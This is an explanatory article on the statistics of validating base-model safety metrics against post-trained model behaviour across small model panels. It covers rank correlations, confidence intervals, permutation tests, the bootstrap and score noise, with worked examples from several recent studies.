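# Validating safety metrics on a few related base models: small samples and confounding

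## Base models, safety metrics and the correlational test

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any passage but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. *Post-training* is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and many developers add reinforcement learning, which trains the model further using rewards for its own answers. The post-trained version is usually called an *instruct model*.

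Safety benchmarks mostly test the instruct model, since that is the version people talk to, but there are good reasons to measure safety earlier, on the base model. A team deciding which web pages to filter out of its pretraining data needs to know whether the filter makes the final model safer, preferably before paying for post-training. A team that builds on other people's models may have ten open base models to choose from and only enough money to post-train one. Discovering a problem late is expensive for both teams. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), which covers the abilities of AI agents rather than safety, points out that changing a model's core abilities after pretraining is very expensive and often works poorly.

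A *metric* here is a score that researchers measure on the base model and propose as a predictor. The *outcome* is the behaviour they want to predict, measured on the same model after post-training. Base models are hard to test with direct questions, because they may continue with more questions instead of answering. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts and counted how often the base model completed them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned course of action, and recorded which one the model picked. Qin and colleagues turned agent tasks into multiple-choice questions and passages to complete. Scores from these methods may not predict how the finished assistant behaves, because post-training is meant to change the model's behaviour.

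### How the test works

The usual check is a correlation across models. Researchers score a *panel* of *n* base models with the metric, then obtain a post-trained version of each. They can post-train every base model with one recipe, which keeps differences in post-training out of the comparison, or use the instruct models that developers have already released, which requires no further training but brings in each developer's own recipe. They then measure the outcome on the post-trained versions, rank the models by metric and by outcome, and compute how well the two rankings agree.

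*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) formally states the goal as finding a function S, computable on base models alone, such that whenever S is higher for model *i* than for model *j*, the post-trained *i* also outperforms the post-trained *j*. A perfect metric would order every pair correctly, and a correlation measures how far a real metric falls short of that.

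The natural statistic for rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, through 0, when the rankings have no consistent relation, to +1, when they are identical. Where no two models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences over all models. Five invented models show how it works. The metric is the share of harmful openings that the base model continues harmlessly, the outcome is the share of harmful requests that the instruct model refuses, and rank 1 goes to the lowest score.

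| Model | Metric | Rank | Outcome | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | 88% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 45% | 2 | 85% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 55% | 3 | 97% | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 60% | 4 | 91% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 80% | 5 | 94% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n = 5, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

ρ depends only on the order of the scores. If model B had refused 40% of requests instead of 85%, it would still have come last, and ρ would still be 0.6. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the raw scores follow a straight line, would have dropped from 0.61 to 0.46. Insensitivity to outliers is the main advantage of ρ when the scores come from different benchmarks.

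In a small panel, ρ can still change a lot when one model's result changes. If model C had refused 90% of requests instead of 97%, it would rank third on the outcome, and D and E would each move up a place. The squared rank differences would then add up to 2, and ρ would be 0.9. A difference of seven percentage points in one model's refusal rate would turn a middling correlation into an excellent one, so a correlation from a handful of models needs a confidence interval.

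### Why panels are small

More models would help, but many developers release an instruct model without its base model. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares every model with its base except Phi-4, whose base version Microsoft withheld over safety concerns. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) has gaps in its results because Qwen3-32B has no public base model of its size and OpenAI released none for GPT-OSS-20B. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), the larger models in Alibaba's latest Qwen generations also lack public base models. The available sample is therefore skewed, since large models and models whose developers worry about misuse are more likely to be missing, and those are the models on which a safety metric most needs to work.

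Developers tend to pretrain several sizes of base model with much the same method and publish them together, as Google did with the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer and one generation that share an architecture, a tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) and most of their data. A panel of a dozen models may therefore contain only four or five families, and models from the same family are not fully independent evidence.

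Compute also limits how many models a study can use. Scoring takes little: Li and colleagues needed about 100 GPU-hours to score 16 base models on all their test material. Post-training takes more, and when they post-trained models themselves, they used three. Pretraining new base models takes far more still. Tice and colleagues put each of their runs, for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, at roughly 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Models with one billion parameters, trained on far less text, need much less compute. Each run in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) finished within 12 hours on 16 H100s, or at most 192 chip-hours, but such models are very different from those that people use.

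### A test on sixteen base models

The study by Li and colleagues is a good example because it follows the usual design closely and reports scores for each model. Its metric, RuDE (rubric-based discriminative evaluation), is based on the idea that a base model that cannot yet write a good answer may still be able to recognise one.

To build the test, a strong model (Gemini 3 Pro) wrote an answer meant to satisfy every item on a checklist, and a second model (GPT-4.1) checked it and sent it back for correction where it failed. Gemini then wrote a worse answer of about the same length that broke a chosen number of the items and satisfied the rest. For example, when an emergency physician asks about resuscitation guidelines, the worse answer might recommend the drug vasopressin in place of epinephrine. The test has 28,683 pairs. The researchers checked 100 by hand and agreed with the labels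 on 92%. They showed each base model two worked examples, then the two answers in random order. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gave the better answer the higher probability.

The panel has 16 base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, in seven series from six developers. Half of the models are Qwen. The averages below cover four benchmarks and use the most heavily spoiled answers as the alternative.

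| Developer | Series | Parameters | Average RuDE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 45.4, 58.1, 61.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 | 7B, 14B, 72B | 41.4, 60.9, 64.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B, 235B | 53.5, 61.4, 63.7, 61.5, 70.9 |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS | 36B | 71.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 106B, 355B | 62.0, 75.2 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi-K2 | 1T | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 78.8 |

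Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% and Gemma 3 4B averaged 45.4%, although guessing between two answers would give 50%. Scores below chance suggest that the metric partly reflects whether a small model can handle the long prompts and the format at all. Outsiders cannot repeat the whole test because Alibaba, where three of the eight researchers work, has not released the base weights of the largest Qwen3 model.

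As the outcome, Li and colleagues used the scores of each developer's own instruct model on the four benchmarks from which they had drawn the questions: AdvancedIF (complicated instructions), PRBench (law and finance), HealthBench (medical advice) and WritingBench (creative writing). Spearman's ρ between metric and outcome was 0.84 on AdvancedIF, 0.78 on PRBench, 0.66 on HealthBench and 0.63 on WritingBench. The Pearson correlations, in the same order, were 0.91, 0.80, 0.67 and 0.62. The abstract reports a correlation above 90%, but only the Pearson correlation on AdvancedIF is that high.

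These figures are still better than what ordinary benchmarks offer. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were only weakly related to the instruct models' results on HealthBench. Qin and colleagues had found the same problem with agents. Six base models had nearly equal MMLU scores, between 86 and 88, but the scores of their instruct versions spanned 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. For perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 on AdvancedIF, slightly above RuDE's, but only 0.04 on HealthBench.

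Li and colleagues argue that the variety of post-training recipes strengthens their case. Six companies trained their instruct models in different ways, none of them built around checklists as far as the researchers know, and the metric still predicted the results. But the quality of a company's post-training is probably related to the quality of its base models, which weakens the argument and makes it unclear how much of the result is due to the base models themselves. A developer with the staff, data and computing power to build an excellent base model can usually do excellent post-training as well. Model size could also raise both scores.

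Their own reinforcement learning experiment partly addresses this worry. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with the same reward and settings. The 14-billion-parameter model finished first and the 4-billion one beat the 7-billion one, as RuDE had predicted. Size alone would have predicted the opposite order for the two smaller models. But three models can finish in only six orders, so an uninformative metric would get the order right one time in six.

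For safety research, the larger limitation is that the outcomes mostly measure quality. The checklists fall into twelve categories, including factual accuracy, relevance, format and length. Only one category is safety, which covers ethical boundaries, refusals of harmful requests and disclaimers. A model could do well on all four benchmarks and still be easy to misuse.

### The missing test for safety metrics

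A search of arXiv preprints up to December 2026 found no corresponding test for safety, in which a safety metric on base models is correlated with a safety outcome on their post-trained versions across a panel. Some studies measure safety both before and after post-training, but for other purposes and on very few models. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared four starting points for safety data in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues studied four main variants of one model.

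Although these studies are small, they give reasons to want the test. Maini and colleagues found that an ordinary base model completed 44% of the harmful openings, while one pretrained on safety-oriented data completed 11%. After safety training, both models scored close to zero on standard benchmarks of harmful requests, leaving almost no difference for a metric to predict. The gap returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which undid much of the ordinary model's safety training. The same metric would therefore look useless or informative depending on whether the outcome was measured before or after that fine-tuning.

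Tice and colleagues found that post-training can also change how models rank. Their variant trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was the worst of the four as a base model, choosing the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered data. After identical post-training, it did better than the model trained on unfiltered data. The variant trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI was best at both stages.

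*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports a sharper reversal among base models that had between 0% and 25% of their training text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. On one set of prompts, the base model with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 for toxicity and the one with none scored 41.4. After preference training, their scores were 27.5 and 38.9. A metric that counted the base models' toxic output would therefore have favoured the model that ended up more toxic. The base models with more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity, so a detection metric, which is more like RuDE, would have favoured the other one. This one experiment, on models of a billion parameters, shows that two reasonable safety metrics can favour different models, but it does not settle which kind of metric is better.

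Research on social bias has come nearer to a correlational test, with mixed results. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found correlations in gender bias above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. The data points were occupations, such as accountant or tailor, within each model, so the high correlations show that a model keeps its pattern of gender bias through post-training, but not whether the more biased of two base models becomes the more biased assistant. Most of the earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that bias in pretrained models correlated poorly with bias after fine-tuning. Those studies mainly tested an older type of model that fills in missing words, and some researchers attribute the poor correlation to measuring bias differently before and after fine-tuning.

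Much of the material for a proper test is already public. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 released base models with one billion parameters each, from three training runs on each of 25 pretraining data mixtures. They gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order, and measured how often the resulting 150 models complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate and the pretraining run for another 32%, so most of the variation between these models arose before post-training. Chang and colleagues did not score the base models for safety, but they released the post-trained models and their labelled responses. A researcher would therefore only need to run a candidate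 metric on the 75 base models to compare it with outcomes across models of the same size.

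## How uncertain a rank correlation is with twelve models or fewer

Few panels have close to the 75 base models that Chang and colleagues used. With a dozen models or fewer, chance can easily produce a high rank correlation or hide a real one.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose a metric carries no information about the outcome. Every order in which the models could finish is then equally likely, so the probability of any correlation is the share of orders that produce it. Five models can finish in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. One order matches the metric's ranking exactly and gives ρ = 1. Four orders differ from it only by a swap of two neighbours, which makes Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Another three contain two separate swaps of this kind and give ρ = 0.8. Continuing the count produces this table:

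| ρ | Orders (of 120) with this ρ or higher | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.117 | 0.233 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 0.175 | 0.350 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the metric is uninformative. The one-sided version counts only correlations in the direction the researchers predicted. The two-sided version also counts equally strong correlations in the opposite direction, which doubles the probability. By convention, a result is called significant when p is below 0.05.

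For the five invented models in the previous section, ρ was 0.6, and an uninformative metric would do at least that well in 21 of the 120 possible orders. Changing one model's refusal rate by seven points raised ρ to 0.9, but even that gives a two-sided p of 0.083. With five models, only a perfect ranking or its exact reverse passes the two-sided test. With four models, no ranking can pass, because a perfect ranking and its reverse make up 2 of the 24 possible orders. *The Failure of the Law of Brevity in Two New World Primates* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández, 2012) gives the general rule that the smallest possible two-sided p is 2 divided by the number of possible orders.

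Larger panels have more possible orders, and a smaller share of them resemble the metric's ranking. The lowest correlation that is significant, called the critical value, therefore falls as the panel grows:

| Models | Possible orders | Critical ρ, one-sided | Critical ρ, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.829 | 0.886 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.564 | 0.648 |
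| 12 | 479,001,600 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| 16 | about 21 trillion | 0.429 | 0.503 |

Statistical software often uses an approximation instead of counting. It computes t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)) and looks up the result in the t distribution. In very small panels this can make a result look stronger than it is. For a correlation of −0.886 among six marmoset calls, Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández report p = 0.019, which is what the approximation gives. Counting gives 24 orders out of 720, or 0.033. That correlation is significant at the 0.05 level either way, but a correlation of 0.829 among six models is significant only by the approximation, which gives 0.042 where counting gives 0.058. A computer can go through all the orders of ten models in seconds, so there is little reason to use the approximation for a small panel.

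### Confidence intervals

A p-value only measures evidence against a true correlation of zero. Someone choosing a base model also needs to know whether the true correlation might be 0.2 or 0.9. The true correlation is the one researchers would find if they could measure an unlimited number of models of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated panels, 95% of such ranges would contain the true correlation.

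The interval cannot simply extend the same distance on both sides of ρ, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The usual remedy is the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near the ends:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

On the new scale, sampling errors are roughly symmetrical. Their typical size, the standard error, comes from a formula by Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*:

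SE = √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3))

For an observed ρ of 0.70 in a panel of eight models, the transformation gives z = ½ ln(1.70/0.30) = 0.867. The standard error is √(1.245/5) = 0.499, so z ± 1.96 standard errors runs from −0.111 to 1.845. Converting the endpoints back with ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives an interval from −0.11 to 0.95. An observed correlation of 0.70 from eight models is therefore compatible with a metric that predicts almost perfectly and with one that is useless or slightly misleading.

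| Observed ρ | 8 models | 12 models | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.36 to 0.90 | −0.14 to 0.85 | −0.03 to 0.81 |
| 0.70 | −0.11 to 0.95 | 0.14 to 0.92 | 0.26 to 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 to 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.68 to 0.97 |

Increasing the sample from eight models to twelve excludes zero from the interval around an observed rank correlation of 0.70, but a true correlation of 0.2 is still possible. Narrowing the interval to between 0.52 and 0.82 would take about 60 models.

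The sixteen-model study of the RuDE metric looks less precise in this light. Li and colleagues give p-values for their correlations but no intervals. The formula puts their Spearman correlation of 0.84 on AdvancedIF between 0.53 and 0.95, and the 0.78 on PRBench between 0.40 and 0.93. The 0.66 on HealthBench could be anything from 0.19 to 0.88, and the 0.63 on WritingBench anything from 0.15 to 0.87. All four exclude zero, so the metric very probably has some relation to the outcomes, provided that the sixteen models count as independent. The data cannot show whether it predicts instruction-following better than creative writing, although 0.84 and 0.63 look very different. (One of the published p-values also seems to be a mistake. A Pearson correlation of 0.67 among 16 models gives p of about 0.005, and the paper reports a value below 0.001.)

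Li and colleagues computed 95% intervals for each base model's score, such as 91.7% to 94.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 on the AdvancedIF pairs. Those intervals measure how much a score would change with a different sample of test questions, not how much the correlation would change with a different sample of models. Thousands of extra questions would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of models.

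Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow for small panels. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data* (Ruscio, 2008) reports that Bonett and Wright tested their formula on simulated samples of 25 to 200, so eight models is well outside the tested range. Ruscio also replaced 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, because earlier simulations had found that intervals of this type often missed the true value too many times. With eight models the multiplier is 2.45, and the interval around 0.70 widens to between −0.34 and 0.97. With twelve it runs from 0.04 to 0.93. However, another standard error that Ruscio tested, by Caruso and Cliff, gives 0.03 to 0.94 for eight models when used with 1.96. Whether the eight-model interval includes zero therefore depends on the formula. The exact count is a better guide, and there 0.70 falls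 short of the critical value of 0.738.

### A preregistered test with five models

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) shows how little can be concluded from five models. The benchmark asks each medical question once as a patient and once as a doctor, and measures how much more of the useful information a model leaves out when answering the patient. Gringras predicted that this gap would be wider in models with more safety training. Before collecting the main data, he used public information to rank six models by the intensity of their safety training, and registered the ranking. The statistical problem is the same as for a score on base models, although the predictor here is a judgement about finished models.

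The registered plan excluded GPT-5.2, whose empty answers distorted its gap, and left five models:

| Model | Rank by safety training | Gap | Rank by gap | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0.38 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 0.37 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 0.18 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 0.31 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0.65 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. Of the 120 possible orders, 57 give a correlation at least that high, which gives the one-sided p of 0.475 that Gringras reports. Llama's and DeepSeek's gaps differ by only 0.01, and swapping their ranks would raise ρ to 0.20.

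Gringras says that the test had low power and that ρ would have had to exceed 0.90 for significance. (By exact counting, 0.90 itself would have been enough for a one-sided test.) He also ran an equivalence test to see whether the data could rule out a relationship large enough to matter. He treated correlations between −0.30 and 0.30 as too small to matter, so the test required the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within that range. The interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, so this test also failed (p = 0.38). The data from the five models supported neither the predicted relationship nor the absence of a meaningful one.

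No result from five models could have passed that equivalence test. Even if the observed correlation had been exactly zero, the 90% interval would have extended beyond ±0.30 with fewer than 32 models. It is even harder to show that a safety metric is useless with a small panel than to show that it works, so researchers who drop a metric because it "did not correlate" in six or eight models may be discarding a good one.

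### Permutation tests, the bootstrap and Kendall's tau

Counting the orders is a *permutation test*. With larger panels, a computer usually draws several thousand random reshufflings of the outcome scores instead of counting every order. The test doesn't assume any particular shape for either score's distribution, which is useful when most models refuse nearly everything and one or two refuse almost nothing. *Testing the significance of a correlation with nonnormal data* (2012) compared twelve methods in simulations and found that, for samples of ten or fewer from extremely non-normal data, the permutation test often did better than the alternatives, including several versions of the bootstrap.

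Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, point out that reshuffling breaks every connection between two scores, so it tests whether they are completely independent, but two scores can be connected and still have a correlation of zero. Suppose a metric predicts well for half of all models and predicts the exact opposite for the other half. The correlation over all of them is zero, but individual panels will show strong positive or negative correlations more often than reshuffled data do. When Yu and Hutson simulated this situation, the ordinary test produced too many false positives, and more of them as the hidden relationships became stronger. They fixed this by dividing each correlation, real or reshuffled, by an estimate of its own variability before comparing them, which kept the false positive rate close to 5% even in samples of ten.

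The choice among tests matters less when the data are normally distributed. In Yu and Hutson's simulations with ten such observations and a nominal error rate of 5%, the ordinary permutation test and the t approximation both gave false positives 5.0% of the time. A normal approximation designed for large samples gave them 12.2% of the time.

A permutation test gives a p-value but no confidence interval. To get one, many researchers would use the *bootstrap*, which treats the panel as the whole population. It draws n models at random from the panel, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates ρ for the new set. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. A refined version, bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa), shifts the cut-off points when the results are lopsided.

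Repeated models are a problem for the bootstrap in small panels. A resample of eight models contains only about five different ones on average, and copies of the same model tie on both scores. In the extreme case of five models in perfect order, the models in every resample are also in perfect order, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1 and shows no uncertainty. The Fisher formula also fails here, because z is infinite when ρ = 1. With five models, perfect order is the only result that can be significant in a two-sided test, and neither method gives a usable interval for it.

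Ruscio compared the BCa bootstrap with three formulas in 176 simulated conditions, using scores with four or five possible values. The BCa bootstrap's coverage was acceptably close to 95% in 90% of the conditions, compared with 56% for the Bonett–Wright formula. The formulas did worst when the true correlation was high, while the BCa bootstrap was erratic in the smallest samples, which had 25 observations, still about twice as many as a panel of twelve models. In one of Ruscio's examples, even a sample of 50 gave ρ = 0.72 when the true correlation was 0.50. The Bonett–Wright interval (0.53 to 0.85) and the simple bootstrap interval (0.53 to 0.86) both missed the true value, and the BCa interval (0.49 to 0.84) barely included it.

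*Kendall's tau* (τ), an alternative to ρ, compares models in pairs. It is the number of pairs that the metric and the outcome put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the five invented models, seven pairs agree and three disagree, so τ = 0.4. *Effective use of Spearman's and Kendall's correlation coefficients* (Puth, Neuhäuser and Ruxton, 2015) found no strong reason to prefer either coefficient for testing whether a relationship exists. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau gives narrower intervals, though some of that may reflect its scale, since τ is usually closer to zero than ρ. When there are any ties, the intervals for Spearman's ρ are more trustworthy. Ties are common in safety data, because a refusal rate measured on 20 prompts can take only 21 values.

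Tau is also easier to translate into decisions. If the scores are normally distributed, RuDE's ρ of 0.63 for creative writing corresponds to a τ of about 0.45, which means that RuDE and performance after post-training rank about 72% of pairs the same way. Someone who used RuDE to choose between two random models would pick the wrong one more than a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that when RuDE places one model above another, there is "strong statistical evidence" that it will also do better after post-training. The interval for ρ, from 0.15 to 0.87, corresponds to agreement on 55% to 84% of pairs. Teams also tend to hesitate between models with similar scores, and RuDE will be wrong about those more often than average.

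### Missed relationships and exaggerated ones

The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a relationship exists. If the true correlation is 0.5, a test on eight models has a power of only about 20%.

Zipf's law of brevity holds that frequent words tend to be short, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in animal communication. They found it in dolphins, with a correlation of −0.51 across 31 types of behaviour, and in Formosan macaques, with −0.43 across 35 types of call. They did not find it in uakari monkeys, marmosets or ravens, which had the fewest types in the data (7, 12 and 18). Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández suspected that low power had misled the researchers. The uakaris' correlation of −0.36 was only a little weaker than the macaques', but with seven calls it gave p = 0.4. With twelve types each, the dolphins' and macaques'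 correlations would not have been significant either. Low power cannot explain everything, because the marmosets' and ravens' correlations were close to zero, but it makes the three negative results much weaker evidence against the law than they first appear.

Significant results from small panels also tend to overstate the true correlation. With eight models, a positive correlation must be at least 0.738 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive result overstates it by at least 48%. The next table gives estimates of the power and the average size of significant positive results, based on the normal approximation with the Bonett–Wright standard error.

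| True ρ | 8 models | 12 models | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% power, average 0.81 | 14% power, average 0.68 | 19% power, average 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 20% power, average 0.82 | 36% power, average 0.71 | 49% power, average 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 44% power, average 0.85 | 70% power, average 0.76 | 84% power, average 0.72 |

With eight models, significant correlations average between 0.81 and 0.85 whether the true correlation is a poor 0.3 or a good 0.7. A reader who sees only the significant results therefore learns almost nothing about how good the metric is. The problem shrinks with more models, and with sixteen, significant results barely overstate a good metric's correlation.

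The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results. Without that filter, Spearman's ρ is slightly too low on average in small samples. For normal data with a true rank correlation of 0.68, a formula quoted by Yu and Hutson gives an average of 0.62 with eight models. A researcher can avoid the filter by deciding in advance to publish whatever the result, as Gringras did. In a field where people mostly hear about the metrics that worked, a correlation of 0.8 from eight models could come from a mediocre metric and a lucky panel.

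### When Pearson and Spearman disagree

In a small panel, whether a result is significant can also depend on which correlation coefficient is used. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a metric on 14 models with safety training intact, missing or altered. The metric measures how clearly a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading text, separate harmful from harmless prompts. The outcome is how often the model complied with 20 harmful requests. Models with a clearer separation should comply less, so the expected correlation is negative.

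The Pearson correlation was −0.546 (p = 0.043) and the Spearman correlation was −0.423 (p = 0.13). Messenger reports both in the abstract and concludes that the metric predicts behaviour in the right direction but with a lot of noise.

The Fisher transformation gives an interval of −0.83 to −0.02 for the Pearson correlation and −0.79 to 0.16 for the Spearman correlation. The two intervals hardly differ, and both range from a very strong relationship to practically none. Only the Pearson interval excludes zero, but it does so too narrowly to show that the straight-line relationship is real and the rank relationship is not.

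Much of the difference comes from one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It had the highest separation, 8.37 standard deviations, and the next highest was 5.67. The size of that gap affects only the Pearson correlation, and the model complied with few requests, which fits the expected pattern. Without this model, the published scores give a Pearson correlation of −0.47 (p ≈ 0.10). Its score is also doubtful, because when Messenger recalculated the separation on resampled sets of prompts, 95% of the results for this model lay between 3.64 and 7.95, a range below the reported 8.37.

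Spearman's ρ is not always the better choice. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, simulated samples of 5 to 1,000 observations. They found that in normal data, Pearson's r and ρ have similar averages, but ρ varies more from sample to sample, especially when the relationship is strong. A panel of models ranging from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters is unlikely to yield normal data, so ρ is still the natural default, but it is important to choose the coefficient before seeing the results.

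### Which population of models?

Every interval above assumes that the models are independent draws from one population. Permutation tests do not require random sampling, but they assume that, without a real relationship, any outcome could equally well have belonged to any model. Models that share data and a developer violate both assumptions, so the formulas usually understate the real uncertainty.

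Even unrelated models would not be a random sample, because researchers pick well-known ones from the skewed set that developers have released. Li and colleagues define their hypothesis as a correlation "across a population of base models" without saying which population. Messenger deliberately chose models that covered different sizes, families and kinds of modification. This is sensible for testing a detector, but it means the correlation doesn't describe any obvious population.

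The composition of the panel can even change the sign of the result. Messenger's 14 models are seven ordinary instruct models and seven whose safety training was missing or altered. Calculated for each group from the published scores, Spearman's ρ is −0.32 among the ordinary models and +0.71 among the others, where clearer separation went with *more* compliance. Neither figure is significant with seven models, and splitting a panel after the fact can easily produce chance patterns. Still, the overall correlation of −0.42 largely reflects the difference between the two groups. A panel with more ordinary models and fewer altered ones would have given a different correlation, and no formula for the standard error accounts for this.

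People usually want a safety metric to predict the behaviour of next year's models, which will be larger, trained on different data and post-trained differently. The models in a panel are not a random sample of those, and a confidence interval does not account for the difference. The population could instead be defined as all the base models that developers have already released. A determined team could test most of them, which would almost eliminate the sampling error, but few people need to predict the behaviour of models whose instruct versions they can already download and test.

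The assumption is easiest to defend for a developer who wants to use the metric on its own models. The population is then every model the developer might produce by varying the data mixture or the random seed while keeping the rest of its method fixed, and the developer can sample from it by pretraining more small models. The developer would know which population the interval describes, although that population includes only models made with its own method.

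## Noise in the scores of each model

A correlation across models takes each model's two scores at face value, but a researcher who repeated the study would get somewhat different scores and perhaps a different ranking. At least six things can vary between repeats, and each needs its own remedy:

| What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|
| Test questions | More questions |
| Wording and layout of the prompt | Several versions of each prompt |
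| Random sampling of the answer | Several answers per question |
| Post-training seed | Several post-training runs per base model |
| Pretraining seed | Several pretraining runs per data mixture |
| Choice of models | More models |

A *seed* is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it determines things like the order of the examples. A benchmark with 10,000 questions can give a very precise score, but only for one model from one pretraining run and one post-training run.

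### Questions, prompts and answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's results into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance exists because some questions are harder than others, so a different set would give a different score. Prediction variance exists because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two models each refuse half of 100 harmful requests. One always refuses the same 50, while the other is equally likely to refuse or comply with any request. With one answer per request, both scores have a standard error of 5 percentage points. With twenty, the standard error stays at 5 points for the consistent model and falls to 1.1 for the other.

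When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, most of the noise was usually prediction noise, which can be reduced by averaging several answers to each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging lowered that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Refusals are noisy in the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that refusal decisions flipped between seeds at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) The verdict from a single answer per prompt matched the verdict from repeated answers 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt.

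Prompt layout can change a score by much more than its confidence interval suggests. Li and colleagues tested this for RuDE by swapping the order of the two answers in every AdvancedIF pair. The average over the 16 models changed by only 0.6 points, which they present as evidence that the metric is robust. But Qwen3-14B fell from 68.5% to 59.9%, and from seventh place to thirteenth. The choice of questions adds an uncertainty of only about ±1.3 points to its score. The other models kept their relative order, so the two rankings still correlate at 0.94, but one such drop would matter more in a smaller panel.

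### Training seeds

Retraining a model with a different seed can change its score more than replacing all the test questions would. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Its scores on a 1,000-question test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The usual error bar for a test of that size was 3.4 points either way, less than half the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs. They had spent weeks interpreting score differences between training datasets, and all of those differences were smaller than this gap. They estimated that they would have needed about 11 runs per dataset to detect even the largest difference, which was 6.3 points.

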